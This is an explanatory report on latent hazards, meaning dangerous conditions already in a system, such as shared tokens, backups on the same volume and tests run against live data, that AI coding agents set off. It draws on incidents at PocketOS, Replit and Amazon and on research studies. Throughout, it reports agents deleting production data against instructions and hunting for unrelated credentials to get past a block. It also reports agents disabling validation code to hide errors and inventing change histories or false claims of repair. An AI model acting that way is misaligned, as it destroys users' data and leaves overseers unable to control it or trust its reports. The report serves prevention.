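# AI agents and latent hazards: finding the dangers already present in a system before an agent sets them off

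## What a latent hazard is and how an agent sets one off

A latent hazard is a condition already present in a system that does no harm until some action or event triggers it. For example, a company might keep its data and the only backup of that data on the same storage volume. This can go on for years without any loss, until someone deletes the volume. The concept comes from the study of accidents in nuclear plants, ferries and aircraft. It is now relevant to AI agents because companies let them run commands on their computers, and an agent carrying out an ordinary request from an honest user can do serious damage if the system was already dangerous.

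Much of the damage on record looks like this. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 reports of agent incidents from 2025 and 2026. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that ran against the live database. (News reports are a poor sample, since a wiped database makes a story and a near miss usually doesn't, so the proportion is only a rough guide.)

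### Agents and the systems they work in

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The user gives a task in plain words, and the model plans a first step and writes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Separate software runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose the next call. This repeats until the model judges the task done. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners in four other countries released guidance on such systems in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance counts an agent's permissions, memory and outside data sources as parts of the agent, along with the model and the tools. Permissions belong on that list because they largely determine the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change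 or delete with the tools and credentials it holds or can find.

The model gets information about its surroundings only from its prompt and the output of its tool calls. If nothing in the prompt, files or error messages it receives mentions that a folder is important, the model can't take that into account.

This report uses several terms from computer operations. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that whoever holds it may do something. Production is the live system that people rely on, and staging is a copy where developers test changes. A backup is a spare copy of data, and it helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the original. DevOps is the practice of having the same people write software and run it. They do this largely with scripts that build programs, release them and reconfigure servers, and coding agents now run the same commands.

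### An invented example: the parts wholesaler

A hypothetical wholesaler of machine parts keeps its stock counts, prices and open orders in a twenty-year-old program. Each evening the firm's web shop writes its open orders to a file, and at two in the morning a job reads the file and updates the stock program. A programmer wrote the job when the firm had several branches, each with its own file. An empty file meant that a branch had closed, so the job responded by deleting all of that branch's records. Only one branch is left, so an empty file would now delete every record the firm has.

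The clerks found this out long ago. They keep one dummy order open in the web shop, for a customer who does not exist, so that the file always has at least one line, but nobody wrote this rule down. The dummy order fails every night and everyone ignores it.

The firm's backups go to the same storage volume as the data. The web shop, the nightly job and the developers' scripts all use the same access token, in both staging and production. That token permits anything from reading an order to deleting the whole volume.

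The day before a public holiday, the office manager asks an agent to clear the failed orders. The agent lists the orders marked as failed, which include the dummy, and deletes them all. On most days new orders would keep the file from being empty, and nobody would notice. On the holiday no orders come in, so the file is empty at two in the morning and the job deletes everything. The backups survive this, but they would be lost if the agent, given the same task, instead found the volume nearly full of error logs from failed orders and used the token to delete and recreate it.

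### Hazard, trigger, barrier and loss

Engineers have argued for decades about what words like "hazard" mean. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In the handbook's example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from people and nobody is harmed. A hazard must also be a state one wants to prevent, so an aircraft being in flight is not a hazard, even though it could crash, because flying is its purpose. By that reasoning, a database is not hazardous merely because it accepts delete commands, but it is if it accepts them from a token left in every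 script.

Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" strictly, only for states of the whole system, and would list the shared token as a cause. Wang and colleagues use it for the particular part of the environment held responsible in an incident report. This second usage is looser but more useful for prevention, because it refers to something a person can fix.

Harm requires a hazard, something of value exposed to it, a trigger, and barriers that are missing or fail. A trigger is the action or event that turns the latent hazard into an incident. A barrier is anything that stops a trigger from causing harm or limits the harm, such as a permission check or a separate backup. These terms apply to the wholesaler's troubles as follows.

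| Latent hazard | Possible trigger | What is exposed | Barrier in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly job reads an empty file as "delete all" | Someone clears the dummy order before a day without orders | Stock counts, prices, open orders | The dummy order, by unwritten custom |
| Backups share a volume with the data | Someone deletes the volume, or the disk fails | The data and every copy of it | None |
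| One token permits everything | A script or agent uses the token beyond its purpose | Whatever the token can touch | None |

Something very like a trigger can occur without the hazard causing harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off the step in which a person approves each command, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents then ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes an entire table, against production. Both tables were scratch tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so no production data went missing and the company recorded no security incident. The company was still as exposed as it would have been if the tables had held customer accounts.

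Wang and colleagues turned the relation between hazard and harm into an experiment. They rebuilt reported incidents offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and one without it, and ran agents on the same task in both. Let $p_1$ be a given model's probability of causing the harm when the hazard is there, and $p_0$ its probability when the hazard is gone. The effect of the hazard on that model is

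$$\tau = p_1 - p_0.$$

The two versions differ only in the hazard, so a positive $\tau$ means that the hazard causes the harm rather than merely accompanying it. One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The hazard is a test suite that uses the production database, and current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In the control version, the tests used a temporary database, and the records remained intact in all 15 sessions. Across all the replications, agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The hazard was therefore almost necessary for the harm but far from sufficient, so one safe run in a hazardous system is little evidence that the next will be safe.

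### Reason's latent conditions

The idea of a latent hazard comes from a distinction made by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) separated active failures, which are errors by people at the controls that do immediate damage, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose damage may lie dormant until they combine with a local trigger. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left harbour at Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because of an oversight by the crew, but the crew was also overworked and too small, managers were pressing for a tight schedule, and a high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship trimmed nose-down. Reason also cited an analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear power plants, which found 387 root causes, about 8% of them initiated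 by operators.

He therefore concluded that safety work should address latent failures first, because nobody can foresee all the triggers, whereas people with enough access to the system and knowledge of it can assess its latent failures in advance. He acknowledged that this approach would fail if latent failures only became visible after the accident. The wholesaler's latent failure is visible beforehand. Anyone who thinks to read the nightly job's code and check what happens to an empty file will find the answer in minutes.

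Reason later changed "latent failures" to "latent conditions". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) attributes the change to the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who pointed out that a decision can create a dangerous condition without being an error. For example, the rule about empty files was sensible when the wholesaler had branches to close. Wreathall also helped draw the first version of Reason's accident model in 1987. The version that became famous is the Swiss cheese model, which *Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented to doctors. In this model, each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

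The main criticism is that this picture describes accidents as a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas call it essentially equivalent to a row of dominoes. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that many losses now arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, and that software in particular does what its developers intended, in a system where that is unsafe, rather than failing as a valve does. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) answers that the domino comparison is wrong because a falling domino is enough to topple the next one, whereas a failed barrier is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, since the next barrier normally holds.

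Hopkins seems right about the dominoes, but his reply doesn't refute Leveson's point about software. That point is important here because the wholesaler's nightly job has never malfunctioned, not even on the holiday, so an inspector who looks only for broken parts will approve it.

The Swiss cheese model can also make accidents seem less likely than they are. If three barriers fail independently, each one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million, but if one stolen or misused token opens all three, the chance is roughly one in a hundred. Hopkins grants that real barriers are often not independent. An appraisal of Reason's work in Safeguard, a New Zealand safety publication, criticizes the model as a static metaphor that leaves out how latent failures build up over time. People who use the model also interpret it differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model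 of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew it well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both are correct.

### What falls outside

An attacker can steer an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Their defences look for the hidden instructions, but a latent hazard contains none. Each of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested did more harm in the incidents that had no attacker than in those that involved prompt injection.

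An agent may also pursue a harmful goal, whether the user's or its own. Removing one hazard then does limited good, because the agent can look for another way to reach that goal. *JANUS* (2026), a study of risks in long agent tasks, distinguishes harmful user requests and planted instructions from the agent's own lapses, such as overlooking latent dependencies or reading the task too literally. Those lapses are the usual triggers of latent hazards.

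When an agent writes a new bug, it creates a new hazard, but once the bug is in production, it is a latent hazard for whoever works on the system next. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks for robots, every instruction is harmless and the danger is in the scene. In one of the tasks, that danger is a spill the robot itself made during an earlier task.

Real incidents can fall on both sides of these distinctions. For example, an agent told to delete nothing without permission might delete a storage volume that also holds the company's backups. PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, lost its production database and backups in much this way in April 2026, according to its founder, Jer Crane, who said the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. Either the agent or the location of the backups could be blamed, so it helps to consider changing one at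 a time. If the backups were stored elsewhere, the company would lose some hours restoring data after the agent disobeyed. Correcting only the agent would leave the backups on the same volume, where a tired employee or a careless script could still destroy them. Moving the backups protects against more triggers than correcting the agent does, so the case counts as a latent hazard, with the disobedience as its trigger. The agent's developer should still fix its fault. The case would not count as a latent hazard if the agent had deleted the backups to serve some aim of its own, because it could then have gone after them wherever they were.

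The order to delete nothing was itself a barrier, but a weak one, because it worked only as long as the agent followed it. Such orders do have some effect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code harmless tasks with and without an explicit statement of what the user permitted. It overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it. But in the Replit incident, the agent deleted the database even though the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission.

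### Why agents set off what people leave alone

A new clerk at the wholesaler would know as little about the dummy order as an agent does. But a clerk works slowly, asks the person at the next desk, and is probably a little nervous about using the stock program.

Agents can act too quickly for any barrier that depends on a person noticing and pressing stop. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that a developer's files were deleted in September 2026, allegedly by Claude Code, at a rate of about 466 files a second.

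Agents also tend to keep going when something blocks them. At PocketOS, the agent hit a credential mismatch and deleted the volume to get around the problem, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Some of this persistence comes from the software around the model. In 500 test scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that three products with permissive settings took actions outside their task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. A fourth product, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products.

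Local customs are mostly unwritten, and Qu and colleagues observe that users rarely list what is off limits. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied. Two files are rubbish. Another looks from its name like an outdated leftover but holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products deleted it. The wholesaler's dummy order is the same kind of hazard, and arguably a worse one, because it really is a failed order.

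Finally, agents take routes that are open to staff but that staff don't use. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident at an Australian government health portal, where the browser held a saved sign-in to a restricted area. Agents used it to enter the area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. *SNARE* (2026) reports that coding agents copied production credentials into files on disk while moving some data, and that agents took unauthorised actions in 19.5% of its harmless tasks. Its method searches for tasks that provoke such behaviour, so the everyday rate is presumably lower. The wholesaler's token had always allowed anyone who held it to delete the storage volume. The volume was safe because nobody at the firm would have considered deleting it to clear some failed orders.

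## Learning from incidents in which agents did the damage

News stories about agents that destroy data tend to focus on the agent because it is the new part. People who run their own systems need different information, which they can usually get by asking four questions about an incident. What was already wrong before the agent started? What did the agent do? Which barrier was missing? Would a person who took the same action have caused the same harm?

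Investigators can test whether a case involves a latent hazard by asking whether an employee who typed the same command would have lost the same data. If so, it does. Whether an employee would ever have typed that command is a separate question, and people who argue about blame often confuse the two.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

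The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to clear the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, when it could have stopped and reported the mismatch. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request consisted of the command volumeDelete and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, leaving him with a three-month-old copy.

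On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Everything that made this possible was in place before that Friday. The token was readable on disk and could do far more than change domains. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately, according to Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

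Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that this broadest type was also the easiest to create. But he describes no ordinary token that can change domains but not delete volumes. If Crane's domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest token that could change them could presumably have deleted the live database.

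Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the old API route made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and recovered the data within 30 minutes (6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

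Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab made clear which copy Railway restored. If the ordinary backups had survived, this hazard was smaller than Crane believed. If the data came from the other site, Crane was right about the ordinary backups, and a barrier he didn't know about saved his company. In either case, nobody at Railway could tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible, so his customers were effectively without their data that weekend.

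A person had very probably already caused the same harm. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a Railway customer wrote to the company's support forum about a database that would not start because two volumes were set to mount at the same place in the file system. The customer had tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them through the API, with the same volumeDelete command, but had picked the one with the production data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) does not mention an agent, though that doesn't rule one out. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. A bot later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it for a while.

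So Railway's staff had described the hazard in writing well before the PocketOS agent set it off. Railway did not make the API delay deletions too until after Crane's post had spread. The forum thread also helps show that a person who sent the same request would have lost the same volume, while one who tried to delete it in the dashboard would have had two days to notice. Railway had protected deletions in the dashboard, which people use, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents tend to go through the API.

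When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane called this a confession. It is weak evidence because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the session and the question, and the explanation may not match what led to the command. The request itself is better evidence, but it shows only what the agent did.

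Crane also complained that Cursor's advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment did not stop this one. He did not say whether PocketOS required a person to approve each command. An approval step might have prevented the loss, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a hurried developer could easily have taken it for a staging volume.

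Later accounts of the case differ in ways that would mislead anyone who compiled statistics from them. 6abc calls the Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday. Crane's post puts it on Friday, and the AI Incident Database gives 24 April. When Crane wrote his post, he had waited 30 hours for an answer on recovery, and his customers were already working again, with gaps, from the three-month-old copy. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports this as a 30-hour outage, although it also says that full recovery took two days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written summary in its AI incident monitor, lists significant data loss but leaves out the recovery.

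### Replit, an old wiki and a television season

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) attributes the deletion to unauthorised commands by the agent. Wang and colleagues, who replicated the incident, attribute it to tests that used the live database. Both explanations can be true, because the agent's commands could set off a hazard that was already in the system. The freeze was not enforced. It was only an instruction to the agent, and the database still accepted deletions from anyone with access, so a person who ran the same tests would have deleted the same records.

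An agent can also set off a hazard without touching the system. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week. One of them kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon said that AI tools were involved in only one of the four, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It did not say whether this was the six-hour failure.

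The latent hazard here was an out-of-date page of instructions. The agent based its advice on the page, and the engineer triggered the hazard by acting on that advice. An engineer who read the page unaided could have made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows a date, an author and perhaps a colleague's complaint, and an agent's summary may leave these out. Amazon hasn't said what the engineer saw, but if the summary did omit these details, the engineer lost clues that the advice might be bad. Engineers might catch such errors by checking an agent's advice against its source, provided the agent names it.

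How many of Amazon's incidents belong in this category is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, the earlier of which listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. That reference was gone before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved code written by AI. That could be true even if AI gave a good deal of other assistance, as the wiki case shows, but not if AI tools played a part in more than one of the incidents.

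First reports that an AI agent caused damage can be wrong, as a case from Swedish television shows. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about AI involvement. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed the human factor. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) noted that her statement did not quite rule out AI. Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated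 and found human error, with no AI involved.

The loss of the season therefore does not belong in a count of agent incidents, and any count that included it on 14 October needs correcting. Engineers can still learn most of the same lessons from it, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore is a hazard whether an editor or an agent deletes the original. Lindqvist said that the main problem was a backup that did not work. Mastiff still has the raw footage but must edit the whole season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

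### A study of 547 failures

To get a broader set of incidents than the news provides, Al Hasan and Biswas used GitHub, a site where developers keep code and report problems with it as "issues". They collected 16,586 issues from the official pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used the votes of three language models to pick out 789 that seemed to describe a safety failure. Three people then read those and confirmed 547.

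The researchers graded each failure from 1 to 5 and rated 326 of them, nearly 60%, as high or critical. High means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and critical means immediate and irreversible harm. In one critical case, the harm was purely financial. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, after receiving a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

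More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration. It is tempting to conclude that these are the most dangerous tasks to give an agent, but the figures can't support that. The number of reports about a type of task is roughly

$$\text{reports} = N \times r \times s,$$

where $N$ is how many such tasks people give to agents, $r$ is the share that fail, and $s$ is the share of failures that somebody reports. The study observes only the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents do 70,000 bug fixes and 1,000 database migrations, that 70 of the fixes and 10 of the migrations go wrong, and that users report every failure. Bug fixing then accounts for seven times as many reports, although a migration is ten times as likely to fail.

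For the same reason, 547 out of 16,586 is the share of complaints, feature requests and other issues that passed the filter, not a failure rate. The proportion of severe failures is likewise a proportion of what people reported, and they are more likely to report a lost database than a clumsy comment. The number of failure labels that the researchers assigned rose from 47 for June 2025 to 100 for July, but without knowing how many people used the tools each month, we can't tell whether the agents had become worse or more people were using them.

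Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the probability of failure for any task, yet they also claim that write access significantly increases the likelihood of a breakdown. Their counts don't establish this, though it is probably true, since an agent that can only read cannot delete anything.

The findings on contributing factors are more useful. One incident can have several, so the counts add up to more than 547.

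| Contributing factor | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | 244 | The agent rewrites part of a program whose structure the user told it to keep |
| Security criticality blindness | 141 | The agent handles a file of secrets like any other text file |
| Agentic hallucination | 136 | The agent tries to repair a login system that works |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | 134 | The agent adds a library without checking that the live system can run it |
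| Reward exploitation | 122 | The agent gets rid of an error by disabling the code that raised it |
| Contextual retrieval failure | 105 | The agent relies on old notes and does not look at the current file |
| Safety guardrail over-triggering | 15 | The agent deletes a list of offensive words that a moderation filter needs |

Every factor in the table describes something wrong with the agent. The classification had no category for a token that grants too much access or a test suite connected to live data, so the researchers could not have found that such things were common. They also left out six agent frameworks because the issues there were mostly problems with tools and local environments rather than failures of the models. Wang and colleagues, who looked for hazards in the environment, found them in most of the harmful incidents they collected. Each study found the kind of cause it had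 set out to record, so neither is good evidence about which kind matters more.

Many of the 547 incidents involve no latent hazard. In one, an agent ignored an instruction to preserve the design of a data-collection layer, broke the layer, and then invented a history of changes that shifted the blame. As far as anyone can tell, nothing about the project made this likely. In another, an agent silenced a type error by commenting out the validation code. Better permissions or backups would limit such damage, but the fault is in the agent, and its developer has to fix it.

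At least one other case in the set also involved a hazard that existed before the agent acted. A user wanted help with an endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests, that kept returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine, took production secrets from a configuration file and put them into a request, which left them in the logs of an outside service. The study classifies this as blindness to security, but a debugging tool on that machine could already read production secrets, much as at PocketOS, and the agent reacted to the obstacle in much the same way. A third case is hard to classify. Over an eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and put 23 days of work at risk. If the developer had no other copy, that was a latent hazard, but it is unclear from the description whether one existed.

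Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate faults in the language model from faults in the software around it. In a sample of 15 cases, they attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the surrounding software. The sample is too small to generalise from, and even these attributions are uncertain because public issues rarely include the agent's internal logs.

For someone preparing a system for agents, the study is most valuable as a list of triggers, the things agents do when a task goes badly. They search for other credentials, change files they were told to leave alone, trust old notes, and claim to have undone a change that is still there. Such a false claim is particularly awkward in an emergency, because the person repairing the damage may be relying on the agent's word. An engineer can't tell from the list which of these actions would be disastrous in a particular system, because that depends on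 what is already wrong there.

### Is the agent or the environment to blame?

Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about an AI agent's part in a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending. The newspaper linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, and quoted employees who faulted engineers for letting the agent act without intervention. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. A role, which is a set of permissions that AWS attaches to a user or program, allowed more than it should have. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also called the event extremely limited, with one of its 39 regions affected and no inquiries from customers, and denied the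 newspaper's claim that there had been a second event.

Amazon is right that the role's permissions limited the possible damage, whether a person or an agent used it, but the employees are also right that having permission to do something foolish doesn't make anyone do it. If an agent uses in its first month a permission that engineers hadn't used for years, the agent has clearly added to the risk.

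A little arithmetic makes it clear why these explanations do not compete. Let $n$ be the number of tasks in a year, $a$ the chance that a task leads to the dangerous command, and $h$ the chance that the command, once given, does harm. The expected number of incidents in a year is

$$E = n \times a \times h.$$

Amazon's explanation is about $h$, which depends on the permissions and other barriers. The employees' explanation is about $a$, which depends on who or what is doing the work and whether anyone is watching. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team does 20,000 tasks a year with a role so badly configured that the dangerous command always does harm. If engineers give that command once in 100,000 tasks, the team can expect an incident every five years. If agents give it once in 1,000 tasks, the team can expect 20 a year. Now suppose the team corrects the role, so that only one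 such command in a hundred does harm. The agents then cause one incident every five years, the same rate as the engineers had with the faulty role. In this example, using agents and misconfiguring the role each multiplied the risk by a hundred, so it is pointless to ask which was the real cause.

The multiplication assumes that correcting the role would not change the agent's behaviour and that the agent would not find a way round the restriction. The PocketOS incident gives some reason to doubt this, because the agent there lacked a credential and went looking for another. If Kiro would also have looked for another credential with a properly limited role, the employees have the stronger case, because tightening one permission would have protected Amazon less than its statement implies. If Kiro would have stopped when it was refused access, Amazon's explanation holds up well.

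An experiment like the one by Wang and colleagues could test Amazon's account if it included people as well as agents. Experimenters would give engineers and agents the same task in a copy of the system that nobody depends on. Half of each group would have the faulty role and half the correct one. If engineers and agents caused harm about equally often with the faulty role and hardly ever with the correct one, Amazon's account would be essentially complete. If only the agents caused harm with the faulty role, the environment was dangerous, but the agents made the danger pressing. Running the agents both with and without a person to approve each command would test the employees' complaint.

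Even without an experiment, an investigator can learn a good deal from a company's records. AWS presumably knows how long the role had been too broad and how often engineers used it for similar work. If engineers had made several thousand changes without incident before Kiro made its own, that would be strong evidence against the claim that any tool might just as well have caused the interruption, but a handful of such changes would be very weak evidence.

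It also helps to look at what each company repaired, because people in these disputes have products and reputations to defend and tend to blame the part that someone else supplied. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything, though he added that the old API route lacked the usual delay on deletion. Computing reported that users on X blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with the work. Railway then changed its own API, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's blog post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

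Amazon's fixes fit both explanations of the Kiro incident. Among other safeguards, the company introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The review applies to people as much as to agents, as one would expect if access controls were at fault. It also gives a second person the chance to object, which is close to what the employees said had been missing.

Amazon reviews such events internally through a procedure called Correction of Error, which should produce something like a postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that followed. The account would presumably record what the engineer asked for, which commands Kiro issued and whether anyone approved them. Publishing these details would do more to settle the argument than another statement about whether to call the cause AI.

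## Learning from failures of earlier automation

Companies ran scripts, order routers and other automatic systems for decades before they had agents, and these systems also set off hazards that had done no harm for years. Accounts of those failures are often better than anything available on agents, because a regulator or the operator's own engineers worked out what had happened. An engineer can use these accounts to write a checklist of hazard types to go through before letting an agent into a system.

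### Dormant code

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges placed millions of unintended orders. Knight lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the American market regulator, the SEC.

The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those out. It still contained a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the routine would have kept sending orders if called, but nothing called it for seven years.

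In July 2012, Knight wrote code to replace an old routine, Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Nobody had an obvious reason to test Power Peg, since nobody meant to use it again. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check deployments or programmers to retest unused code after changing it. The SEC thought either rule might have exposed the problem. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

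Knight's attempt to undo the change made things worse. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and these began to run Power Peg too. Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter of its book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes a milder example. As a test, Google's engineers cut off access to one database out of a hundred and found that important services depended on it. They could not reverse the change because the procedure for doing so was faulty and they had never tested it. They restored access within an hour by another method.

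Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to let an independent consultant review its software releases and emergency procedures, among other things (SEC, 2013). It had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only a repeat of the exact problem. This is a good reason to organise a checklist by type of hazard, because with a list of past incidents, Knight would have checked only its test data.

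### Empty input read as "everything"

Google has an automatic process that shuts down a server installation and wipes its disks. During routine testing, engineers submitted two requests in a row to shut down the same small installation. The first attempt failed. When the process ran again, its query for the machines in the rack returned an empty response. The process passed the empty response to the machine database as a filter, and the database sent every machine in all such installations worldwide to be wiped.

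A filter is a set of conditions $F$. It selects, from the whole collection of machines $M$, those that meet all of the conditions:

$$S(F) = \{m \in M : m \text{ meets every condition in } F\}.$$

Each added condition can only shrink the selection, so with no conditions, $S(\varnothing) = M$. Filters normally work this way, as when an online shop shows all its goods to a customer who has ticked no boxes. A list of machines to wipe follows the opposite convention, so if the list is empty, no machines are wiped. Either convention is safe by itself, but it is dangerous when one program produces an empty answer that means "nothing here" and the next program uses it as a filter.

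Google's engineers moved the traffic to larger installations within an hour, so users experienced slower service at worst. Rebuilding most of the capacity took three days, and the rest took a month or two. Google attributed the incident to a lack of sanity checks on the commands that the automation sent, but did not say how long the checks had been missing. Earlier tests had presumably not repeated a request after a failure.

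Schulman and Perot (2018) described a central service at Google that applies sanity checks and rate limits to operations such as shutting down racks. They dated it to 2009 and credited it with preventing many outages. Google gives no date for the disk erasure, so it is unclear whether the service was a response to it. A rate limit would have limited the damage even if nobody had thought about empty filters.

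In another chapter of the book, Google describes a related mistake. Its engineers had configured a large storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused, for speed. A year later, another piece of automation treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the whole cluster. Google still had other live copies of the data.

### A code path that only unusual data reaches

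A latent hazard can be recent. The one behind Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had existed for two weeks, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full.

On 29 May, Google added new checks to Service Control, the program that decides whether a request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota. The new code would crash if a policy contained blank fields. On 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields went into the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

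Google had released the code one region at a time, which is the usual precaution. But no policy called for the new checks during the release, so the faulty lines never ran, and the release in each region showed only that the program worked when they weren't used. *Emergency Response* describes a similar, earlier failure at Google. Engineers first tried a new feature on a small part of the system, but the trial did not include one rare configuration keyword. A later change combined the feature with that keyword, went out everywhere at once, and crashed the entire fleet.

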